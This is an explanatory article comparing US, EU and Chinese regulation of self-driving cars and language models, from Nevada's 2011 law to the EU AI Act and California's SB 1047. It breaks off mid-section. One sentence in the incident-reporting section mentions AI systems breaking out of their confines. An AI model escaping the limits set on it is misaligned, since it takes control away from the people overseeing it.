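# Why governments regulated self-driving cars and language models differently

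## What is being compared, and who can regulate it?

A self-driving car does all of its own driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions, without anyone inside having to watch the traffic. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. American states started passing laws about self-driving cars in 2011. Governments began to focus seriously on language models in 2023, after chatbots had reached the general public.

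Self-driving cars and language models both rely on neural networks, which learn their behavior from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, describe driving software that predicts the movements of other road users with transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, and they mention experiments with language models for the same job. For a government, one obvious difference is that driving software comes inside a car, a product with a single purpose and a century of law around it, while a language model is software that people can use for almost anything.

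### Automated driving and the SAE levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. Nearly all such systems work only within set limits, such as a mapped district, a range of speeds or fair weather.

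The standard's six levels differ in how they divide the work between the system and the person. The examples below come mainly from the US Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
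| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives, within set limits | Need not watch, but must take over on request | Driving in slow freeway traffic; first on sale in 2021 |
| 4 | Drives, within set limits, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Rides as a passenger | Robotaxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles and other cities |
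| 5 | Drives wherever a typical human driver could | Rides as a passenger | None on the market |

To a passenger, a level 2 car can look just like a self-driving one because it steers and keeps its distance, sometimes for miles. But the system can miss hazards, and the person behind the wheel has to catch them. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the standard, offers a rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The design determines the person's role, so someone who ignores the road at level 2 is still the driver, though a bad one.

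This is why level 2 driver assistance is a separate matter. A licensed human is still in charge of the driving, and a state can keep applying its ordinary traffic law to that person. From level 3 up, nobody in the car is driving while the system is engaged, so lawmakers have to make someone else responsible for what happens. The boundary depends partly on the manufacturer, which decides under the standard which level a feature belongs to. Some official figures also combine the two categories. The crash reports that American regulators collect cover level 2 systems as well as automated driving systems. SAE International advises against the word "self-driving" because people use it so loosely, but the word is usable if it refers only to level 3 and above.

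### Models, chatbots and agents

A general-purpose AI model can be used for many different tasks, such as drafting a letter, summarizing a contract and writing software. The European Union's AI Act defines it as a model that "displays significant generality," as quoted by the law blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, points out that other companies can also build such models into many different systems of their own, so the developer may not know at release what the model will be used for.

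An automated driving system is built for one task, under conditions its maker states. A regulator can at least ask whether the system performs that task under those conditions, though answering is harder. The Congressional Research Service found no standardized way to evaluate the safety of systems at levels 2 to 4. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, warns that manufacturers can tune a system to do well on test scenarios they already know. A regulator of general-purpose models faces the same difficulties, plus an open-ended list of tasks. Ullrich and colleagues also note that adapting a trained model to a particular task changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, so earlier validation no longer holds. They were writing about driving software, but chatbot developers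 adapt their models in much the same way.

Much of the political argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark," which makes it difficult to use in a statute. Legislators have tended to use measurable criteria instead, such as the size of the developer or the amount of computation used in training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic arithmetic steps.

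An AI agent is a system built on a general-purpose model that takes actions with little supervision. If you ask a chatbot for a cheap flight, it replies with text and you decide whether to buy. An agent can book the ticket, and it might also run code, send messages or change files on a company's servers. Moving from chatbots to agents is a little like moving from level 2 to level 3 in driving automation, in that a person stops checking each step before it takes effect. The analogy is limited because a robotaxi stays inside a fixed service area, while an agent with internet access may have no comparable boundary.

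### Kinds of rule

In his 2023 talk *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who had studied automated driving since 2011, asked whether the developer must prove that a product is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous, and what happens while its safety is uncertain. Different kinds of rules give different answers, including on whether the product can be sold in the meantime.

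Under prior approval, nobody may sell or use a product until an authority permits it. Prescription medicines work this way, and they stay off the market while evidence is lacking. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the standard, and the regulator checks afterwards. The United States uses self-certification for new cars. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, 2017 guidance from the federal vehicle safety agency, NHTSA, explains that manufacturers certify compliance with federal safety standards before they sell. Certification covers only what the standards cover, so a maker can certify a self-driving car's seat belts and mirrors without certifying anything about how well its software drives.

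A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of oil platforms in British waters have to write one. Safety cases suit equipment too complicated for a checklist, because the operator has to explain why the precautions are enough. An authority can demand a safety case before granting approval, but a company can also write one for its own managers, which binds nobody else.

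Other rules take effect once the product is in use. Incident reporting rules require a company to tell an authority when something goes wrong, much as American employers must report a death at work. Since 2021, makers of automated vehicles in the United States have had to report crashes if the system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The duty is newer and patchier for AI. Three American states have passed laws on it, but Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (November 2026) that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after AI systems broke out of their confines.

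A recall requires the maker to fix or replace a defective product at its own expense. The Congressional Research Service notes that car manufacturers sometimes carry out a recall by sending a software update over the air. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the model just as quickly, but it cannot recall a model that it has published for anyone to download.

Liability after harm relies on the courts. If a ladder collapses because of a bad weld, the injured person can sue the manufacturer, and the threat of damages is supposed to make manufacturers careful. The Trump administration has embraced this approach for AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects it to lead to disputes over who should pay.

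Preemption occurs when a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules, as when a state forbids its cities to set their own minimum wage. It can leave an industry with a single set of rules, strict or lenient, or with none if the higher level doesn't adopt any. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

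### Who holds power over each technology

American law divides responsibility for regulating cars and drivers between the federal government and the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and manages recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, enforce traffic law and regulate insurance and liability. In 2017, NHTSA expected this division to remain largely unchanged for automated driving, and it strongly encouraged states to leave regulation of the systems' safety design and performance to the federal government.

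But an automated driving system is vehicle equipment, which is a federal matter, and it also does the driving, which has always been a state matter. An article in ACC Docket, a magazine for corporate lawyers, noted this overlap at about the same time. The International Transport Forum goes further and argues that separate rules for drivers and vehicles do not fit automated vehicles, and that governments need new arrangements covering the whole driving system.

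In practice, states have been largely free to regulate self-driving cars. Federal law bars a state from setting a vehicle safety standard that differs from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance. This appears to leave states free to set standards where no federal one exists, and by March 2026 NHTSA had completed only one rule on automated vehicles, which covers protecting occupants in a crash. The Congressional Research Service counts 43 states with legislation on automated vehicles as of February 2026. Their rules vary on permits, backup drivers and whether a company may run a commercial service or only tests.

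No American agency has a comparable role for language models. An executive order of June 2026 divided the work among the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency and several others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order invites companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new frontier model before they share it with other trusted partners. It does not require a license, and it relies largely on powers the agencies already had.

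At the state level, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). States may not keep that power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a stated federal goal of replacing the patchwork of state laws with a single framework. Language models have no obvious equivalent of the line between vehicle and driver, so the argument over which level of government should regulate them starts almost from scratch.

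The European Union sorts its rules by product. A vehicle needs type approval, in which an authority checks its design against common technical requirements before the maker can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) updated the procedure for automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law, records a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year under the small-series approval scheme. The 2026 regulation lifted the limits for cars that park themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

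The AI Act covers general-purpose models, and its rules for their providers began to apply in August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, according to the Commission's guidelines (copy at PPC Land, 2025). In Europe, a car needs an authority's permission before it goes on sale, but these duties do not include getting such permission for a model.

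### The puzzle and how to judge an answer

From 2011 on, American states and then other governments opened public roads to self-driving cars, which they mostly presented as a gain in safety. From 2023 on, many of the same governments discussed language models as a danger to contain. This may seem surprising, since a car can kill a pedestrian and language models at the time mainly produced text. But there was some reason to welcome the cars. An estimated 39,345 people died in American traffic crashes in 2024, and a car that drove better than people do could save many lives. Governments' rules also don't always match their rhetoric, since a government can warn about a technology but require little of it, or promote one and still require a permit. Explaining the difference therefore requires first establishing how much the rules differed, as well as the rhetoric.

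There are five explanations to test. Politicians may have followed public opinion, if voters feared one technology more than the other. Visible harm may have led to rules, since a car crash leaves a victim and a wreck, while damage from a chatbot can be hard to see or trace. Companies in each industry may have lobbied successfully for the rules they wanted. Framing, which means presenting an issue so that some features stand out and others recede, may have made the car look like a lifesaver and the model like a threat. Or existing law may explain the difference, because self-driving cars entered a field that already had regulators, standards and insurers, and language models did not.

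The easiest way to test a proposed cause of a law is to check whether it came first. A crash or a shift in opinion cannot explain a law that legislators had already passed. Coming first proves little, though, because in a busy decade some event will precede almost any law.

Comparing countries is a harder test of an explanation. Ullrich and colleagues call AI regulation around the world "very heterogeneous," so there are many differences to explain. If people in two countries were equally worried and only one government wrote strict rules, worry was not enough to produce them. The same comparison can be made between American states, which have fewer background differences.

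An explanation also has to fit both technologies. Companies in both industries lobby, so lobbying can explain the light rules for cars only if AI companies wanted something different, lobbied less hard or lost. Likewise, if surveys found people as wary of self-driving cars as of chatbots, public opinion could hardly explain why governments welcomed the cars and worried about the chatbots.

The comparison covers only two technologies and a few dozen governments, and more than one of the explanations could be partly right. The two starting points are also twelve years apart, so a government that had grown warier of all new technology in the meantime would look as if it had singled out language models. One way to check for this is to look at how the same governments treated self-driving cars after 2023.

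## How did self-driving cars get onto public roads?

In early 2011 no American state had a law on self-driving cars, so they were probably legal. The legal scholar Ryan Calo reasoned in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (2011) that a car may drive itself wherever no law forbids it. AB 511, a bill then before the Nevada legislature, would remove any doubt in that state.

### Nevada, 2011

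A committee of the Nevada Assembly, the legislature's lower house, heard the bill on April 7. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) show that the bill combined two unrelated proposals, one on parking for electric cars and one on self-driving cars. Google was campaigning for the bill, and its lobbyist David Goldwater presented the self-driving proposal.

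Goldwater talked mostly about business. He argued that a state whose law was ready before the technology would be more likely to attract engineers and factories, and that Nevada would not have to offer grants or new tax breaks. He also said the cars would be safer and burn less fuel. One member asked whether the development work would really come to Nevada, and Goldwater could not promise it. Another asked whether the motor vehicle department would have to run the tests itself or only allow them. A third asked if he could send his children to their grandmother's house alone in the car, and Goldwater told him that would someday be safer than driving them himself.

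Earlier that afternoon, the committee had spent much longer on whether a nonprofit that drove elderly people should need a carrier's certificate. A taxi company objected, and the head of the state transportation authority warned that lives were potentially at risk. Self-driving cars did not yet compete with anyone for passengers, and nobody came forward when the chair asked for opponents of AB 511.

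The Assembly passed the bill 36-6 on May 30 and the Senate passed it 20-1 on June 6, according to the Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011). The governor signed it ten days later. The bill originally also covered electric car parking, so some of the few votes against it may not have been about self-driving cars.

The law required Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles to adopt regulations authorizing autonomous vehicles on the state's highways. As codified in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* (2013), it required those regulations to set minimum safety standards and insurance requirements, restrict testing to particular areas, and specify the requirements a car must meet before it could operate on a highway. The department's first draft, *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011), covered certification, vehicle registration and a special endorsement on the driver's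 license.

The first law in favor of self-driving cars also put conditions on their use, which no law had prohibited. In *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, Calo called the law a great development but thought the cars still had to show their safety and savings "in a controlled environment."

The bill also used the term "artificial intelligence," years before most legislators had reason to think about AI. As introduced, the bill defined the term as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings." Goldwater told the committee that the car used AI, and this doesn't seem to have alarmed anyone.

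### The states that followed

Florida and California passed their own laws in 2012. California's law required its motor vehicle department to write rules for testing and public use, which led to the state's permit system. The law's sponsor, state senator Alex Padilla, emphasized safety, arguing that the technology could save lives because human error causes most crashes.

By November 2017, 21 states and Washington, D.C. had passed legislation on self-driving cars, and governors in five states had issued executive orders, according to *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), written for Nevada's legislators. These measures varied. Some states had only commissioned a study. Utah had authorized its transportation department to run a testing program and review federal guidelines, while other states already allowed cars to operate at various levels of automation.

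Arizona at first regulated self-driving cars by executive order, without a statute. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving cars and set up an oversight committee. In March 2018 a second order allowed cars with nobody inside. Companies had to declare in writing that the car complied with traffic law and federal standards, and that it could bring itself to a safe stop if the system failed. Companies certified this themselves, and the state required no test. Later that month an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's testing but left the order in place.

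Nevada had also loosened its rules by then. A 2017 law, AB 69, allowed fully autonomous vehicles if they could detect a failure and reach a reasonably safe state on their own. Testers had to report certain crashes, but local governments could no longer impose taxes, fees or other requirements on the vehicles. The law also protected developers from liability for damage caused by other people's unauthorized modifications. According to Stinnesbeck, the law was meant to attract the industry to Nevada while maintaining sufficient safety.

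At a hearing on AB 69, recorded by the Nevada Legislature (2017), a speaker said the department's regulatory authority was "being scaled back," including some safety standards. The 2011 statute required the department to adopt regulations ("shall"), whereas the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* (2020) only allows it to do so ("may"), as long as the regulations impose no additional requirements on testing or operation.

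Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, had helped develop the argument that automated vehicles were probably already legal. In Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, he suggested that this argument had contributed to the loosening of regulation. "Once you have specific legal frameworks implemented, then the rules become more onerous," he said. If the cars were already legal, a state that wanted to attract them had little reason to write a detailed law.

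### Why federal guidance was voluntary

The federal government began more cautiously than the states. In May 2013 NHTSA, the vehicle safety agency, published a policy statement that described large potential safety benefits from self-driving cars but advised states to allow them only for testing. States were free to ignore this advice.

In September 2016 the Obama administration issued a longer policy and asked manufacturers to send NHTSA a letter explaining how they had dealt with 15 safety topics, such as cybersecurity and what the car does when something fails. It also raised the possibility of prior approval for automated vehicles, which would have needed a new law from Congress. A year later the Trump administration replaced this policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The new guidance cut the list to 12 topics, dropped prior approval, and stated that companies did not have to submit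 anything or delay testing.

Both administrations relied on voluntary guidance partly because of how federal vehicle law works. Under self-certification, NHTSA cannot hold a new car back for approval. It can write binding safety standards, but they must be objective. Courts enforce this requirement strictly, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so existing standards tend to specify equipment or measurable performance, such as stopping distance. There was no accepted test for whether software drives well, so NHTSA had little to put in a standard.

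The lack of early rules was also partly a choice. Both administrations worried that such rules would freeze a technology that was still changing, and NHTSA could still order a recall if a vehicle proved dangerous. A government more worried about the cars could have pressed Congress for stronger powers. The 2016 policy discussed the idea, but the next administration had no interest in it.

### The first SELF DRIVE Act

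Congress tried to turn the guidance into law in 2017. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act 54-0, and the full House passed it by voice vote in September. The bill would have required companies to submit safety assessments and started the process of updating federal safety standards. It would also have raised the number of vehicles a company could exempt from existing standards and preempted state rules on the vehicles' design and performance.

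The Senate's companion bill, AV START, had similar aims and easily got through committee in October 2017. Its sponsors then tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Several Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein of California and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, objected. They thought the bill would override state safety rules before any federal standards existed to replace them. They also wanted to stop companies from forcing injured people into private arbitration, an issue trial lawyers had pressed.

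The death in Tempe in March 2018 made these objections harder to dismiss, though the senators had already raised them. The sponsors offered changes and looked for a larger bill to attach theirs to, but they ran out of time in December, and both bills expired when that Congress ended. Most of the opponents wanted stronger safeguards in the bill and were not rejecting self-driving cars. The House had passed its bill without a recorded vote, but the legislation met serious opposition in the Senate, where opponents were able to block it.

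Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, tried again in 2020 and 2021, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive (2026), but neither attempt succeeded.

### The framework of April 2025

By 2025 robotaxis were carrying paying passengers in several cities, and the federal argument for them had changed somewhat. When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new Automated Vehicle Framework on April 24 of that year, he described "an innovation race with China." Loyola (2025) welcomed the framework in the same terms in *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. He compared leadership in self-driving cars to the national power that came with Ford's Model T, but he considered the most important benefit to be the countless lives he expected the cars to save.

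A government that mainly wants fewer deaths might wait for proof that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, while one that thinks it is racing other countries has a reason to let companies expand before that proof exists. The framework listed safety, innovation and commercial deployment among its priorities, but its first measures were to simplify crash reporting and to make it easier to test and sell vehicles.

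The administration also abandoned AV STEP, a voluntary federal program for self-driving vehicles that the Biden administration had proposed in its last days. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the agency did so because industry comments suggested that few companies would join and safety advocates thought a voluntary program would not do enough. The voluntary approach had lasted since 2013, but by 2026 few companies or safety advocates defended it.

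### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

In January 2026 Latta and Dingell released a draft of a new SELF DRIVE Act, which covered SAE levels 3 to 5 and relied on safety cases. According to Sidley, it would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety.

Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to complete a safety case for each version of its automated driving system. The safety case would have to describe the hardware, the software and the conditions in which the system can drive, and explain how the system detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses and how it reaches a safe stop. The manufacturer would certify that it had completed the safety case and show it to NHTSA on request, but would not need NHTSA's approval before selling the car.

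Sidley points out a legal problem with this. The draft would put the safety case into a federal safety standard, which has to be objective. But it asks whether a system responds "appropriately," and a manufacturer and a regulator could honestly disagree about that. If NHTSA rejected a company's safety case, the company might argue in court that it never had a clear standard to meet. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely.

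If a manufacturer completed a safety case that complied with the act, no state or city could ban the sale of its vehicle or the vehicle's introduction into interstate commerce. Sidley expected this to override many existing state rules, but perhaps not all. Because the clause covers making and selling vehicles, a state might still be able to regulate cars already on its roads, for example by revoking a company's license to operate.

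Other parts of the draft made concessions to each side. Companies could carry paying passengers, within limits, while testing vehicles that did not meet every federal standard, but they would have to report serious crashes and total miles driven. Level 4 and 5 cars would have to give passengers a way to stop the car and get out.

A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee took up the bill on February 10. The committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) lists Latta as the only sponsor. Dingell, who had withdrawn her name, voted no. The bill advanced 12-11 on a party-line vote.

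Smart Cities Dive attributes the votes against the bill to concerns about preemption and weak data-reporting requirements. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already asked for more data on cars that stop unexpectedly, after robotaxis blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco. Nobody quoted from the debate wanted the cars off the road. Dingell still expected a bipartisan law eventually, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said the issue would take time to get right.

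In 2017 the same committee had approved the first SELF DRIVE Act with no votes against it. That bill also had a preemption clause, so preemption alone can't explain the change. One likely reason is that states and cities had more to lose by 2026. In 2017 preemption mostly affected rules about test cars, but by 2026 it could affect how a city dealt with commercial fleets already on its streets.

### Automated trucks

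Legislation on automated trucks advanced more easily in Congress. On May 22, 2026, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62-2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill for roads, bridges and transit that included the first federal framework for automated commercial trucks and buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarizes its terms, but despite the paper's title, only the committee had passed the bill, not the full House.

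The truck provisions also rely on a safety case but set a clearer goal. The manufacturer would have to show that the vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver, under a national standard that the Department of Transportation would have two years to write. A person would have to be on board any automated vehicle that carried hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote drivers would have to hold the proper license and be in the United States, and their hours monitoring a truck would count toward the legal limit on driving time. The bill would give labor representatives seats on a rulemaking committee and fund training for drivers and mechanics.

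These terms probably helped, since they kept people in some of the jobs that the trucks threatened. Preemption was also less of an issue, because federal law already overrides many state rules on truck safety and the bill only confirmed that this applies to automated trucks. But the 62-2 vote is a poor measure of enthusiasm for driverless trucks, because the bill also funded roads and bridges across the country, and very few members wanted to vote against that.

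Resistance was greater outside the committee. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) described public wariness and even litigation as the trucks moved from testing to deployment.

### Brake pedals and competency standards

NHTSA could change its own rules without waiting for Congress. Many federal standards assume that a car has a human driver, which is a problem for companies such as Zoox, whose robotaxis have no manual controls. Companies can ask for an exemption, but the main one for commercial use covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025, Zoox applied for this exemption from parts of eight standards, and it was still waiting for a decision in mid-2026. A separate House bill would have raised the limit to 90,000.

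NHTSA could also rewrite the standards. In March 2026 it proposed dropping the requirements for windshield wipers, defrosters and a visible gear display in vehicles without manual controls. On June 26 it proposed doing the same for hand and foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Tesla stood to benefit because it planned to sell its Cybercab robotaxi without the usual controls. In July the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said it would "absolutely" consider ending steering wheel requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

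A car without a brake pedal would still need brakes, and they would have to stop it within the same distance as before. As Covington notes, the brake standard does not cover whether a car brakes at the right moment. That used to depend on the driver, but in a driverless car it depends on the software, for which no federal standard existed.

In July Morrison announced plans to fill this gap. NHTSA would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and develop tests for them, and it aimed to finish the rules before the end of President Trump's term. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) connects the plan to a series of incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses. Morrison wanted standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know for certain whether its vehicle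 complied. If NHTSA succeeds in writing them, it will have solved the problem that kept its guidance voluntary.

The plan became official policy on September 3, 2026, when Duffy published a national strategy for automated vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists safety as the first of four objectives, followed by regulatory certainty, American innovation, and routes that let vehicles cross state lines easily. The department also promised the first safety standards for what it calls automated vehicle competency. Duffy repeated both of the older arguments, safety and business, when he said the technology could reduce deaths and improve mobility and promised to help companies "build faster."

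In June a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved a global technical regulation for automated driving systems, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and others. The regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

### A weaker consensus

By mid-2026 governments in some of the places with the most robotaxis wanted more control over them. Texas had opened its roads in 2017 without requiring a permit, but it now required companies to get state authorization for commercial driverless service. The new rules came after one robotaxi in Houston had tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and another had driven into floodwater, as ABC13 Houston reported in *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

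San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to Congress. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) traced them to traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during power outages. Kevin Mullin, a Democrat who represents part of the Bay Area, introduced a bill for national standards to keep the cars out of the way of emergency crews. City leaders supported it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). NHTSA agreed at least that there was a problem, and Morrison called interference at emergency scenes "not acceptable."

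These disputes were about how the cars should operate, and hardly anyone in Congress proposed banning them. When Nevada's legislators considered the cars, almost nobody had used one, and they mostly asked what the state might gain. In 2026 members of Congress had constituents who had ridden in the cars or sat in traffic behind one. The cars were still allowed on public roads, but there was much less agreement about who should set the conditions.

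Congress settled none of this before the November elections. The Senate was slow to write its highway bill, and its leaders blamed the number of committees involved (Roll Call, 2026, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*). In July, Sam Graves, the chairman of the House transportation committee, postponed a floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). The existing highway programs were due to expire on September 30, and Congress extended them only to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

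By early November the full House had neither debated nor voted on BUILD America 250. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely with fewer than 20 working days left. Davis writes for Transportation for America, a campaign group that wants Congress to abandon the bill. Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to lead the transportation committee from January, wants to base a new bill on it. Up to a third of the committee's seats could change hands before then. The SELF DRIVE Act is further from passing, since the Energy and Commerce Committee included no major provisions on self-driving cars in its part of the highway bill.

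## How did governments come to write rules for language models?

In April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act, which became the first major law on AI. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, and lawmakers added rules for the models themselves later.

### How the EU's law came to cover models

The Commission's draft would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. For high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control, the makers of a system would have to manage its risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The maker of a chatbot would mostly have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. The Commission wanted to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, and to spare companies from having to follow different AI rules in each member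 country.

Such a law is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the model has no particular use. If a small company built a hiring tool on a large developer's model, the draft would have required the company to show that the tool met the high-risk requirements, without knowing how the developer had trained the model. The member governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, first tried in November 2021 to leave general-purpose systems mostly outside the law. They changed course in 2022, and the position they adopted that December would have extended some of the high-risk duties to these systems. ChatGPT had been released only six days before they adopted it, so it can't have prompted the change.

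It probably did make the European Parliament stricter. In June 2023 Parliament voted 499-28 for a version with separate duties for developers of "foundation models," roughly the same as general-purpose models. These developers would have to find and reduce foreseeable risks to democracy and the environment as well as to health and safety.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, and that codes of conduct, at first without penalties, would be enough for model developers. France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to compete with American companies.

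The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties but made most of them fairly light. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Heavier duties apply only to the most advanced models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk."

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

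In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the law's rules on high-risk uses, which had been the core of the original draft. It did not propose delaying the main duties for general-purpose models.

### Italy and China in 2023

Italy's data protection authority acted on ChatGPT while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made the chatbot unavailable there. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. A bug had also just exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

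ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, after OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a step asking users to confirm their age. Italy was the first Western country to take a chatbot off its market, and it didn't need an AI law to do so. Its complaint was about personal data rather than dangerous abilities, and it acted under the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018.

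China wrote new rules within months. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft on generative AI in April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures in July, which took effect on August 15. Providers must keep their services from producing content that undermines state power or national unity, and their output must reflect "core socialist values." Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice this works as prior approval, because the authorities test a chatbot before they accept its registration. They had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

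The regulators presented the measures as a balance between development and security, and they softened the draft considerably. The April version would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version requires companies to take effective steps to improve it. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, not research or a company's internal use. China had binding rules for chatbots before any Western government did, but wrote them mainly to control what the public could read.

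### American promises and orders, 2023 to 2025

The US government first relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Congress did not pass a licensing law. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recalls 2023 as the year companies insisted they were "pro-regulation." In July the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had voluntarily committed to test models before release, let outsiders test them too, protect the model weights from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nobody could fine a company for breaking these commitments.

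President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The stated reasons included the risk that models would help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The order did not let the government stop a release. Two days later, 28 countries and the EU signed a nonbinding declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier models.

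A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and President Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His party had called the order a hindrance to innovation in its platform, and three days later he ordered agencies to undo any policy that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reporting regular but never finished it, so the only federal duty aimed at frontier developers lasted less than fifteen months.

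### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature tried to write more durable rules. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Wiener argued that the state should act before a disaster happened and that Congress would not act.

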